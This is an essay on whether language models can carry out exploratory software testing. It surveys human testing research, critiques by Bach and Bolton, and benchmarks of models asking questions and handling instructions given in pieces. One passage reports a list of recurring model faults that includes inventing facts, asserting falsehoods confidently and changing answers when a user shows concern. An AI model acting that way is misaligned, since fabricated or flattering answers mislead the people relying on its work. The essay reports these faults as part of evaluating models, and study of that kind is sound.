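# Can language models carry out open-ended inquiry? The evidence from exploratory software testing and related tasks

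## What exploratory testing requires of a tester

In exploratory testing, a tester looks for problems in software by learning how the program works, designing tests and running them at the same time, without a script. Suppose a tester plans to spend an hour renaming and rearranging columns on a shared task board, a program like Trello or Focalboard in which a team moves cards between columns such as "To do" and "Done". Early on she deletes a column that holds three cards. The column and its cards disappear, which seems reasonable, but the counter at the top of the board still shows twelve tasks and she can see only nine. So she drops her plan and searches for one of the missing cards by title. The card turns up. She opens it and finds that its status is blank. When she picks a new column for it from a menu, the page crashes.

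In scripted testing, somebody fixes the inputs, steps and expected results in advance, and the tester compares what happens with what was expected. A script for the same feature might consist of one instruction, to delete a column and check that it disappears. A tester who followed it would have recorded a pass and moved on. The exploring tester searched for the card only because the count was wrong, and tried to move it only because its status was blank.

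In *Exploratory Testing Explained*, the software tester James Bach (2003) defines exploratory testing as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". He treats it as a matter of degree, on a scale that runs from following a document that prescribes every detail to coming up with every test idea on the spot. Most human testing falls somewhere in between.

*History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015) traces the term "exploratory testing" to Cem Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*, parts of which Kaner had written in 1983. It then meant little more than quick tests and whatever came to mind. In the early 1990s a group of testers adopted the term because the usual phrase, "ad hoc testing", had come to suggest careless work. In 2001 Bach and Kaner agreed that an exploratory tester controls the design of the tests while running them and uses what each one reveals to design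 better ones. They disagreed about the term's limits, as Kaner also required that the tester be under no obligation to follow prepared materials or to write the tests up for others to reuse. The longer definition that Kaner published after two meetings in 2006 includes interpreting results as part of the work and stresses "the personal freedom and responsibility of the individual tester". In 2015 Bach dropped the term from his own teaching because he considered all testing exploratory to some degree.

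Bach thinks scripts are useful for checks that must run exactly the same way every time, or for clients who want a record of every step. But he argues that once a script has run without revealing a problem, running it again is usually less likely to reveal one than running a new test.

### Charters

Exploratory testers still work with a purpose. A session often begins with a charter, a short statement of what to investigate. Bach gives about a dozen examples for a decision-analysis program named DecideRight. In one, the tester works out the program's decision algorithm by experiment, rebuilds it in Excel, and uses the copy to check the original. Another consists mostly of two questions: whether there is any way to corrupt a saved file, and how anyone would know.

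Neither charter contains steps because, Bach argues, whoever writes a charter cannot yet know which steps will be worth taking. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, where nobody would write out all their moves before seeing the pieces, because "the puzzle changes the puzzling". The charter's writer knows what the client cares about, but only the tester will find out what the program does, and only while testing it.

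In *Session-Based Test Management*, Jonathan Bach (2000) described how he and his brother James ran a team this way. Testers worked in uninterrupted sessions of about ninety minutes, each with a charter and a written report at the end. They could leave the charter if they came across an important problem elsewhere, and they recorded how much of their time they spent off it. If a tester spent nearly the whole session off the charter, the manager rewrote it to fit what the tester had done and saved the original for later. This practice makes sense if the charter is a statement of purpose rather than a set of instructions, because its author expects the tester to learn things the author did not know.

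Charters vary considerably in how much they tell the tester. TMAP's *Exploratory Testing (ET)*, a guide for practitioners, allows a charter to include test ideas but not a fully prepared set of test cases. Even within that limit, a manager who names the screen to look at has already made some of the tester's choices.

### The oracle problem

When the task board crashed, the tester could call it a bug without asking anyone. The three missing cards are harder to judge. The designers may have wanted a deleted column's cards to move to an archive where search could still find them. They may have meant to delete the cards but forgotten to remove them from the search index, or they may never have thought about cards in deleted columns. The screen looks the same in every case, and in the first, the counter may be the only mistake.

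In software testing, an oracle is whatever lets a tester decide that observed behaviour is wrong, such as a crash, a specification or a user's reasonable expectation. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Crashes are easy to recognise as wrong, so automated tools have long been able to search for them. *CrowdOracles*, by Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, points out that beyond generic rules such as "the program should not crash", an oracle needs human input in some form.

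In practice testers rely on partial evidence. Michael Bolton, a tester who teaches with James Bach, lists comparisons they can make on his website, DevelopSense. A program's behaviour may conflict with its past behaviour, its makers' claims, comparable products, what users want, its evident purpose or the law. It may also conflict with another part of the same program, as the counter did with the board. Bolton warns that an inconsistency isn't always a problem, and that an oracle can lead a tester to see a fault that isn't there or miss a real one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a piece on Kaner's website, gives this as one reason why skilled testing is complex mental work and never becomes routine.

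*Automated Soap Opera Testing Directed by LLMs and Scenario Knowledge* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from a study in which six professionals were observed testing Android apps. One of them removed a podcast from AntennaPod, a podcast player, and noticed that it still appeared in a list headed "Get surprised". This was odd but arguably harmless. The tester tapped it to see what would happen, and the app crashed. The tester found this clear bug only by being curious enough to follow up a doubtful one. The developers later fixed the stale list entry.

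### Five abilities

*What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?* (Bolton and Bach, 2025), a sceptical talk about language models as testers, lists ten things that testing demands, from modelling risk to explaining how the testing went. Five abilities cover most of what researchers have tried to measure in language models, and a session that Bach described in 2003 uses all five.

A tester had four hours to check a popular photo editor against Microsoft's compatibility rules for Windows. He began by walking through the menus and found a dialog box for limiting the program's memory. He set the limit to 5%, made a canvas 100 inches square, filled it with purple dots and started applying special effects. The first, a ripple, produced an error message about insufficient memory. This was acceptable, and he now expected every other effect to produce the same message. None of the others he tried did.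 They ran for five minutes and then the program crashed. He raised the memory limit to its maximum to see what difference that made, and the whole operating system froze. He had lost his notes, but within half an hour he had found enough to fail the product.

1. Choosing what to try. Nobody had pointed Bach at the memory setting. He picked it out of a long tour of menus because stability was one of the requirements.
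2. Triggering a failure. The right area was not enough, since the crash needed a low limit, a huge canvas and an effect, all together. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, grade bugs on this basis, from those that are visible at once to those that appear only when three or more inputs combine.
3. Recognising the failure. A program that drives the hard disk for five minutes might just be slow. Bach had the ripple effect's prompt refusal to compare it with.
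4. Asking for missing information. Earlier he had met some image-quality controls that he did not understand, and he made a note to ask whether the client would pay for time to study them. The sample report that Jonathan Bach printed, on a mapping program, contains a similar query: how is the tester to know which details should appear at which zoom level?
5. Revising one's picture as answers arrive. The ripple message changed what Bach expected of every other effect, and so changed what he did next.

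A tester can use one of these abilities while barely using another. Another of the professionals whom Su and colleagues watched crashed the app by pressing a button at random, triggering a failure while hardly choosing what to test. Someone who clicks at random all day will trigger many failures but recognise only the crashes. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) reports focus groups in which practitioners agreed that exploration turns up more significant defects, though one added that this may hold only "if you know what the faults may be". Some also worried that exploration makes bugs harder to reproduce afterwards.

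Recognising a failure and revising one's picture of the software both depend on keeping track of what is going on, which human-factors researchers call situational awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the idea in work on pilots, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will follow. On the task board, the tester reaches the first level when she notices that the counter still reads twelve, the second when she works out that the cards exist but belong to no column, and the third when she suspects that moving one of them will cause a problem. A tester can stop at the first level, noting that the counter looks wrong without considering why.

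Writers on AI safety use the same phrase to mean that a model knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training, under test or in real use. A model could say that it is probably being evaluated and still fail to notice that the button it pressed did nothing. Here the phrase always has Endsley's meaning.

### How well people do it

To score a tester, researchers have to know what there was to find, so they often plant bugs, meaning that they put faults into a program on purpose. Three measures then do most of the work:

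- Recall = bugs found ÷ known bugs
- Precision = correct reports ÷ all reports
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a program has 10 known bugs and a tester files 8 reports, 4 of which correctly describe different known bugs. Recall is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and precision is 4 out of 8, or 50%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 44%. Because F1 stays close to the lower figure, a tester can't get a high score by reporting everything, or by reporting one certain bug and stopping. The scores also depend heavily on which reports count as correct. If the researchers accept only the bugs on their original list, a tester who reports a real bug they missed loses precision. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, avoided this by adding every valid new bug to the list.

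Itkonen and colleagues ran one of the few controlled comparisons of exploratory and scripted testing. Bach had admitted in 2003 that no valid studies existed and that his own success stories proved nothing. In the original experiment, published in 2007, 79 students tested jEdit, a text editor, with both planted and natural bugs. Each student spent one 90-minute session exploring and another running test cases they had written beforehand. They found an average of 7.04 bugs when exploring and 6.37 with test cases, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), but writing the test cases had taken about seven additional hours. The replication removed the time limit. Its 51 students found 5.47 bugs by exploring and 6.06 with test cases, again not a significant difference, but exploring took 4.58 hours of work and using test cases took 19.47. The students also filed fewer false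 reports when exploring, 1.84 each compared with 2.90.

The replication has weaknesses. The students reported their own hours, and 48 of the 51 did the scripted part first, so they already knew the program when they started the exploratory part, though not necessarily the features in question. In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Bolton wrote that the 2007 study had "some pretty serious problems" and complained that people who write about exploratory testing commonly mistake it for a technique.

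Afzal and colleagues found a far larger gap with the same editor. They gave 70 people, 24 of them working professionals, 90 minutes each, and the explorers found an average of 8.3 bugs against 1.8 for the scripted group. However, the scripted group had to write its test cases within the 90 minutes, which probably explains most of the gap. The time spent writing less easily explains why bugs that needed three or more inputs made up 10% of what the explorers found and 3% of what the scripted group found. Together, the experiments support the claim that explorers find roughly as many bugs with much less work, but there is no good evidence that they find more when time is unlimited.

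Each student in the replication tested a set of features with 48 known bugs, using one method for each half. The average student found between 11 and 12 of the bugs, even though the students had been taught testing techniques and knew this kind of program. That recall of about 24% is a rough human baseline. Together the students found 46. The hours a student spent exploring had almost no correlation with the number of bugs found (0.025). In *More testers*, an experiment with 130 students, five people who worked two hours each found 71% more bugs than one person who worked for about ten. The variety in what different people try seems to matter more than how long any one person tests.

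### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text, but a tester has to press buttons and look at what happens. In *Generating Exploratory Test Suites with ChatGPT*, André and Alves gave GPT-4o screenshots of five applications, and it wrote "exploratory" test cases that the researchers then carried out. Many of the tests were good. But the model never saw the results and so couldn't use them to choose its next test, which means that by Bach's definition it was writing scripts.

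An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A poor result can come from either the model or the harness. For example, if the harness discards old screenshots, even a model with good judgement may fail to notice that a card has vanished. A trajectory is the full record of observations, reasoning and actions in one run.

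A harness can also take over some of the tester's choices. After watching their six professionals, Su and colleagues built a system in which one agent planned, a second operated the app and a third looked for bugs. The system reported 34 bugs, of which developers confirmed 13 and fixed 3. Both the system and the professionals started from the same kind of list of steps, but the professionals repeatedly departed from them, for example by misspelling a web address on purpose or cancelling a translation halfway through. The system explored much less around its steps than the professionals did, and it reported more things that were not bugs.

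## Two software testers question ChatGPT and its successors

In the summer of 2023 Jason Arbon gave ChatGPT a multiple-choice question about boundary testing from a LinkedIn poll. Arbon had co-written *How Google Tests Software* and was building AI tools for testers. Boundary testing means trying values at the edges of what a program accepts, such as 0, 1, 100 and 101 for a field that takes numbers from 1 to 100. Arbon asked more questions, and the conversation grew to almost 9,000 words. He published it in an article called "Testing: Bolt-on AI" and wrote that ChatGPT's responses were better than what he would have added himself.

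Arbon had tagged James Bach and Michael Bolton in his post, and they spent about forty hours on a reply. Bach published an analysis of the conversation as *Appendix: ChatGPT Sucks at Being a Testing Expert* (2023). Bolton responded to the rest of the article in *Response to "Testing: Bolt-on AI"* (2023). He called ChatGPT's performance mostly poor, often spectacularly so, though he thought parts of a few answers seemed reasonable.

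Their main complaint was that ChatGPT answered the question at all. The values worth trying depend on the program, for example on how it stores the number and what happens if the number is wrong. Bolton argued that an expert tester would have rejected the idea of a single right answer and started by asking questions. When Arbon pushed for something better, he sometimes got a modest improvement, and he moved on once he was satisfied. Bolton compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. Arbon knew enough about testing to see when an answer fell short, so the improvements depended on his expertise.

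The conversation is weaker evidence about how ChatGPT responded to correction, because Arbon never told it that he doubted an answer. When Bach and Bolton expressed doubt in their own experiments, ChatGPT sometimes made a useful revision. They also found that it might admit a mistake, describe a better procedure, and then make the same mistake again.

Bolton also objected that Arbon hadn't tested anything, since testing means operating a product and observing what it does. That is true, but it weakens both sides' arguments. ChatGPT had no software to operate in this conversation, so the exchange shows how a 2023 chatbot talked about testing, but not whether a model that could operate software would investigate well.

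### Not asking, and forgetting

While they worked on the reply, Bach and Bolton wrote down the faults that kept recurring and called them "syndromes". Their first list had fifteen, and the one they presented in Ljubljana in October 2025 had nineteen, including inventing facts, asserting falsehoods with confidence and changing an answer as soon as the user shows concern. They have revised the list as models changed. In 2023 it included "blindness", the inability to reason about pictures or even accept them, but they removed that entry from the list on DevelopSense in May 2024 because GPT-4o could take images as input.

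Bach was not very impressed by that advance. His *WAIT #2 Peer Conference Report* (2024) describes a workshop at which a tester, Mario Colina, gave GPT-4o a technical diagram. The model made surprisingly good sense of the diagram but interpreted the same graphical pattern differently in two places. Bach imagined ordering beef Wellington from a dog whose owner says it can cook, and getting scrambled eggs with a little dirt in them. A diner could be amazed that the dog cooked anything and still want a different chef.

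The fault that matters most for exploration is "incuriosity", which Bolton and Bach define as failing to ask necessary questions or seek clarification. In *Testing ChatGPT's programming skills* (2024), Bolton gave the example of a programming task whose purpose was unclear to him. He wanted to know whether the program was part of a larger system, whether speed mattered and whether anyone would suffer if it was wrong. ChatGPT wrote the code without asking about any of this, which Bolton thought no competent programmer would have done.

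However, an experiment in the Ljubljana slides complicates the diagnosis. Bolton and Bach gave models a weak specification for a feature that reminds customers to renew their accounts, and asked whether it was complete. GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, replied that the specification did not state how customers would be reminded or how often. Bolton had wanted ChatGPT to ask questions like these before writing code. So a model could identify missing information when asked to look for it, even if it didn't do so when given a task to finish. That is still a serious weakness in a tester working alone, with nobody to prompt it.

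They then asked the models, "Are you sure this is right?" They repeated the exercise 25 times for two models at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. GPT-3.5 stood by its review about four times in five and the other model always did, which is evidence against the claim that models change their answers whenever someone expresses concern. The list of gaps in the specification differed a good deal from one run to the next. Bolton and Bach call this variation a bug for anyone who reads only one answer and a feature for anyone who collects the ideas from all of them, although someone then has to sift them. Groups of human testers benefit from the same kind of variety.

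"Forgetfulness" covers several problems. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. By default it also carries nothing over from one session to the next, whereas a human tester gets to know the project and the team. Bach and Bolton also noticed that models rarely refer to their own earlier output, even when it is still within the text they can take in. A harness can save notes and show them to the model again, which helps with long sessions and with work spread over several days, but it can't make the model use them. On the task board, a harness could easily save the counter's reading, but the tester would still have to think of comparing it with the visible cards. The 2025 list has a related entry, "manic", for models that rush a conversation and fail to track the state of a shared task. This is close to a lack of situational awareness in Endsley's sense.

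The list is useful as a set of things to watch for, but much less useful as a measurement, because Bach and Bolton don't report how often most of the faults occur or how often human testers commit them. They do say that the faults come and go, and give this as a reason to repeat every experiment many times.

### The recipe experiment

In *Seriously Testing LLMs* (2025), Bach complained that enthusiasts show a demonstration once rather than ten or fifty times, and rarely read the output closely. In Ljubljana later the same month, he and Bolton reported that Bach had asked ChatGPT 4,080 times for simple test data in JSON, a standard data format, and that 57% of the attempts had failed.

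In the same post, Bach proposed a method for checking whether a model's answers are consistent. The tester asks the model at least ten times to list every item of some kind in a text. Then, for each item that appeared on any list, the tester asks many times whether it is in the text. A consistent model would produce the same list every time and answer yes for every item on it. The method needs no answer key because its oracle is inconsistency among the model's answers, like the mismatch between the task board's counter and its columns.

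Ten days after that post, Bach announced the first results in *Serious Data From Testing LLMs* (2025). He gave the models a text containing four recipes, for pumpkin pie, French onion soup, apple pie and beef Wellington, and asked them to list the ingredients of the apple pie. He tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, and Llama and Gemma, which are families of models from Meta and Google that anyone can download. He ran each model at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and with two styles of prompt. The "soft" prompt was simply the request for the ingredients, while the "hard" prompt began with two more sentences, explaining that the text contained several recipes and that the model should ignore all but the apple pie. The experiment used 6,310 prompts.

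Bach's report on the experiment uses three main measures:

- Miss rate = 1 − mentions ÷ (distinct items × number of lists)
- Repudiation = denials ÷ (distinct items × number of lists)
- Ambivalence = items missed or denied at least once ÷ distinct items

Suppose ten lists name 20 different ingredients between them. Twelve ingredients appear on every list, and the other 8 each appear on five. That makes 160 mentions out of a possible 200, so the miss rate is 20%. Even if the model's later answers contain no denials, its ambivalence is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

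With the soft prompt, most of the models, but not GPT-4.1, also listed ingredients from the other recipes. The longer prompt added two sentences that gave a reader no new information, but it greatly reduced the miss rates of Gemma and GPT-3.5. Llama also kept closer to the apple pie recipe at the two lower temperatures, though it still missed about a quarter of the possible mentions at 0.4. At 0.8, the instruction seemed to have no effect on it. GPT-4.1 became slightly less consistent at temperature 0 with the longer prompt.

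Llama denied every ingredient it had listed, whatever the prompt or temperature. GPT-3.5 did the same with the soft prompt but improved considerably with the hard one. GPT-4.1 denied nothing. With the hard prompt, Gemma denied only the egg, but did so every time. With the soft prompt, it had included the egg in all ten lists and never denied it. Bach admitted that he could not explain this.

These are measures of consistency, which can diverge from correctness. A model that always listed beef as an ingredient of apple pie and always stood by it would score perfectly. If it listed beef by mistake and then correctly denied it, it would lose marks. Bach notes that most of Gemma's denials with the soft prompt were corrections of this kind.

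The task was also closed, since Bach chose the text, the question and when to stop. Each prompt included the recipes and everything else the model needed, so it had nothing to explore and did not have to remember its earlier answers. The experiment supports Bach's narrower point that one good answer is poor evidence of reliability, because a small change of wording can change the results a great deal. The four models also differed widely, with GPT-4.1 nearly perfect, and newer models have since replaced them all.

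### What ChatGPT contributed

Arbon compared using ChatGPT to mentoring a junior colleague, who does better after a few leading questions, and never claimed that it could work unsupervised. Roseberry (2023) defended a similar use in *Fuzzy ideas for fuzzy problems*. A tester can quickly read a model's list of twenty things to test, and loses a minute or two if the list is useless. In Bolton's experience, checking ChatGPT's output took far longer than producing it. Roseberry and Bolton can both be right, since a test idea takes much less time to judge than a long argument about testing. A bug report falls somewhere in between, because somebody has to reproduce the bug.

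André and Alves, whose GPT-4o wrote tests from screenshots, tried to find out how good such ideas are. They used five applications and six prompts, and compared the resulting tests with two exploratory sessions by professional testers on each application. The simplest prompt supplied screenshots and asked for exploratory tests. The most successful one made a separate request for each feature, described the application briefly and told the model to consider unusual uses. This is how many faults each found:

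| Application | Two human sessions | Simplest prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readme.so | 10 and 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Par de Jarro | 10 and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Omni-notes | 2 and 5 | 4 | 5 |
| ActivityDiary | 5 and 8 | 0 | 2 |
| AnkiDroid | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the best prompt, GPT-4o's 203 tests found 19 faults across the five applications. The weaker of the two human sessions on each application found 18 in total, and the stronger found 34. Together, the ten human sessions recorded 185 tests and found 52 faults, counting repeats. Part of the difference is probably because the testers could follow up anything odd, while GPT-4o had to write all its tests in advance, but the study can't separate this from the testers' skill.

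Some of the tests were impossible to run because they referred to things that did not exist, such as buttons. This was true of all six tests that the simplest prompt produced for AnkiDroid, a flashcard app, but of only 8 of the 203 from the best prompt. Three of the applications came with known faults graded by how hard they were to reproduce, and the generated tests found only the easy one. But tests from two of the prompts revealed that leaving a section's title blank in Readme.so duplicated the previous section, a fault both testers had missed. André and Alves also showed tests from the best prompt to 13 testers without saying who or what had written them. Twelve said they would use the tests in an exploratory session, but only five thought they needed no additions.

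*Benchmarking results* (2026), a blog post by a tester who has taught the subject for some twenty years, describes a small trial with a newer model that could operate the program being tested, a to-do app full of bugs. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked through GitHub Copilot and a browser-control tool. It found 4 problems when given a single prompt asking it to list them. It found 40 when the tester guided it with 14 prompts, directing it to the app, the code and the automated tests it had generated. The tester had found 45 a year earlier without AI and now found 73 with it. A company had assessed another 57 testers on the same app, and they found an average of 13.5.

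The tester decided what counted as a problem, knew the app well and apparently tried each arrangement only once, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between 4 and 40 is still hard to dismiss. The model already had the ability to find much of what it found under guidance, but with one prompt it stopped long before finding it. Some of the 14 prompts may have only told it to keep going or look at the code, and a harness could send such prompts automatically.

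### Who answers for the work

Experiments can measure how often a model asks questions, contradicts itself or misses a bug, and the results can change with each new model. But Bach has also argued that such tools are conceptually as well as practically incapable of effective testing, according to a summary of his talk in Systems Digest's *James Bach Shares His Opinion on #SoftwareTesting and #ChatGPT* (2023). He does use them, and mentioned on his *Satisfice Blog* in March 2026 that he was "vibe coding" test tools, meaning that he had a model write the code.

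In *Responsibility is the Human Moat*, Bach (2026) bases the human role on responsibility. At sixteen, Bach was working as a video game programmer but could not sign a binding contract until California gave him the legal status of an adult. He had the skill for the job, but his employer also needed someone it could hold to an agreement, and Bach argues that no AI can be held to one. In a set of principles written with his brother Jonathan and Bolton, he concludes that human oversight would be necessary "even with highly reliable AI".

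A model that found every bug would still not be answerable for its report, so no bug count could refute this argument. But the argument doesn't show that a model can't investigate. Under the principles, an agent is a tool whose operator is responsible for what it does, even when the operator isn't watching. An agent could therefore carry out a whole testing session alone, as long as somebody competent answered for the result. The argument also depends partly on law, which can change. Companies aren't natural persons, yet they can sign contracts and be sued, although they do act through people.

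Bach argues that supervising AI properly often takes considerable time, but managers adopt AI to save time, so they will end up rewarding people who skip the supervision. In testing, the temptation to skip it depends largely on the agent's precision, which can be measured. If nine of its ten bug reports are correct, checking them takes little time, but if only one is, the person responsible may spend longer on the false reports than they would have spent testing the program.

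## Asking follow-up questions and keeping track of the answers

Bolton and Bach complained that ChatGPT didn't ask questions, but a tester who asks poor questions is not much better off than one who asks none. Suppose a detective has 16 equally likely suspects and a witness who truthfully answers yes-or-no questions. Eight suspects have beards. If the detective asks whether the thief had a beard, either answer rules out eight people. If he asks whether the thief was the butler, he will probably hear no and still have 15 suspects.

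Information theory measures the difference in bits. An answer that halves the number of equally likely possibilities is worth 1 bit, and one that cuts it to a quarter is worth 2. The detective doesn't know in advance which answer he will get, so he has to average over the possible answers. This average is the question's expected information gain. For a yes-or-no question with a probability p of a yes:

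- Expected information gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For the question about the beard, p is 1/2 and the gain is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can yield on average. For the question about the butler, p is 1/16. A yes would give 4 bits because it would identify the thief, but the chance of a yes is only 1 in 16. A no gives about 0.09 bits, so the average gain is about 0.34 bits. The detective needs four questions to find the thief if he halves the list each time, but an average of 8.4, and as many as 15, if he names suspects one at a time.

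The formula assumes the witness is always right. If she gets one answer in ten wrong, the question about the beard is worth only 0.53 bits. Her answers may also make the detective doubt something he thought he had settled. Suppose she remembers that the thief held a lamp in his left hand. Only two of the suspects are left-handed, so the detective prepares to arrest one of them. Then she mentions that she was watching in a mirror. The two left-handed suspects are now probably innocent, and the 14 he had dismissed are suspects again. His uncertainty has risen from 1 bit to 3.8, even though he is closer to the truth.

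Asking good questions and updating on the answers are separate abilities, and the number of cases a detective solves doesn't show which one he lacks. A detective who asks excellent questions could still arrest the wrong man if he doesn't revisit his earlier conclusions. Another might ask questions at random but draw every correct conclusion from the answers.

A tester asks questions by trying things in the program. On the task board, searching for the missing card by title was a good question because the result would show whether the card had been deleted or hidden. The formula requires a list of possibilities and their probabilities, though, and the tester had not been given one, as she would have been if she had 16 possible faults to divide in half. Much of exploratory testing consists of working out what belongs on the list.

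### Choosing what to ask

*QuestBench* (2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and had them pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, picked correctly for 98% and 91% of the problems in two school maths sets, but for only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. GPT-4o did about as well in maths but scored only 27% in logic and 24% in planning.

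The prompt made a large difference to some of these scores. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score from 8% to 34% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on one of the maths sets from 48% to 97%, but it lowered GPT-4o's planning score from 24% to 16%. A low score from a single prompt may therefore understate what a model can do. But the researchers told every model to pick a question, so a reluctance to ask can't explain the failures.

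QuestBench requires a model to find only one question. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) introduced AR-Bench, a set of 6,040 puzzles in which a model has to keep asking. In the detective cases, it tries to identify a murderer by questioning five suspects one at a time, each with a role that either helps or disrupts the investigation. In the situation puzzles, it asks questions to work out the story behind a strange event. In the number puzzles, it tries to guess a secret four-digit number with no repeated digits, using the feedback on each guess to choose the next.

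The number puzzles resemble the case of the 16 suspects. If the first digit can be zero, there are 5,040 possible numbers, or about 12.3 bits of uncertainty, and a computer can calculate how much each guess should reveal on average. Nobody can do that calculation for the detective cases. Some of the suspects' answers are also meant to mislead, so the model has to revise its beliefs well in addition to asking good questions. The researchers scored the questioning as well as the final answer, which helps to distinguish a model that asked badly from one that asked well but drew the wrong conclusion.

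Here, as in QuestBench, the model gets a puzzle with a definite solution and is told to ask questions. Some newer work studies questioning without a definite solution. *DLawBench* (2026) evaluates models through multi-turn legal consultations. A client describing a dispute has rarely left out exactly one fact and may not know which facts matter, so the model's position is much closer to that of a tester with a charter. *Re-Search* (2026) uses a two-player questioning game to study how models come up with ideas, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) is about agents whose job is to draw information out of people.

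### Instructions in pieces

People often leave things out even when they have all the details in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to pass on complete instructions to a chatbot and did so only 34% of the time. Models don't make up for this by asking. In another study the paper cites, humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question.

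Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces to test what happens when the details come out gradually. In one school maths problem, a language model playing the user began by asking how long Jay would need to prepare for a snowball fight. Its later messages might add, one at a time, that he is fighting his sister, that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say 3 hours. The right answer is 5, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

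The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were then among the best. They ran every instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

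The models scored about 95% as well as they had with the original wording when the pieces came as a list in one message, but scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one per turn. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 46 on database queries and from 97 to 73 on code. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that a model got credit for its best answer in a conversation. This makes the drop more striking, because a model that received the pieces gradually could make several attempts, while one that received them all at once had only one.

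They then asked whether the models had become less able or only less consistent. For each instruction they calculated two figures from the ten runs:

- Aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks ten times and succeed in 60% of the runs. The first always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, so its aptitude averages 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves nine of the tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last one, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90, which indicates a problem with consistency rather than ability.

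Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Setting the temperature to 0 still left a gap of around 30 points in the two models tested that way.

Aptitude is a lenient measure for pass/fail tasks, because a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten gets full marks. The result means that the models could usually still do the task some of the time, which is little reassurance to anyone who wants to give an agent one job and leave it unsupervised.

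### Answering too soon

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to premature answers. A model guesses the missing details, proposes a full solution, and then keeps it when the real details arrive. In the code and maths conversations, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks the models mostly answered straight away, so there was little to compare. On most tasks the answers also grew longer with each attempt, until the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. The models seem to have kept adding to old solutions when they should have started again.

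Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59 to 77. It had scored 91 when it received the same pieces in one message at the start. The main difference between the 77 and 91 cases was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own answers.

The comparison by timing is weaker evidence because models may answer early when a problem is of a particular kind, such as one that looks complete but isn't. An early answer also isn't always rash. When eight people checked a similar set of conversations for *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), they found that some of the supposedly necessary pieces of information only confirmed what one would assume by default.

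Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the explanation more directly. They took conversations in which a model had failed at a task it could do from a single message. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model redo everything after that point. They tried this with each earlier reply in turn. In 76 of 157 pass/fail conversations (48%), replacing a single reply was enough to turn the failure into a success.

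Trying every reply gives a model several chances, so it will sometimes succeed by luck. Li and colleagues therefore reran 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the edits. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average. This suggests that the old replies do hurt performance, though luck probably accounts for some of the 48%.

Deleting everything the model has written is not a good remedy. Across all the pass/fail conversations, blanking every earlier reply turned 51% of the failures into successes but made 15% of the successes fail. It made results on code worse on average, perhaps because the early drafts contained useful work. A harness that deleted a tester's old notes would likewise lose the correct observations along with the mistaken conclusions.

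These conversations test how well a model updates its answer much more than how well it asks questions, because the user supplied each piece of information whether or not the model asked for it. A model that replied "go on" until the user had nothing left to add would have done very well. But Laban and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models that more information was coming, because they wanted to measure what models do by default. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the models were unable to wait.

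### Models of 2026

Newer models have since replaced all 15. Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Losses were smallest in Python, where some models lost just 10% to 20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, ran eight models on four of the tasks in September. Average accuracy fell from 92% with a single message to 55% with the pieces spread over several turns. These are the percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5:

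| Task | Luna, one message | Luna, in pieces | Sonnet 5, one message | Sonnet 5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96 | 93 | 97 | 88 |
| Maths | 95 | 77 | 95 | 65 |
| Databases | 94 | 43 | 94 | 42 |
| Tool calls | 87 | 41 | 95 | 51 |

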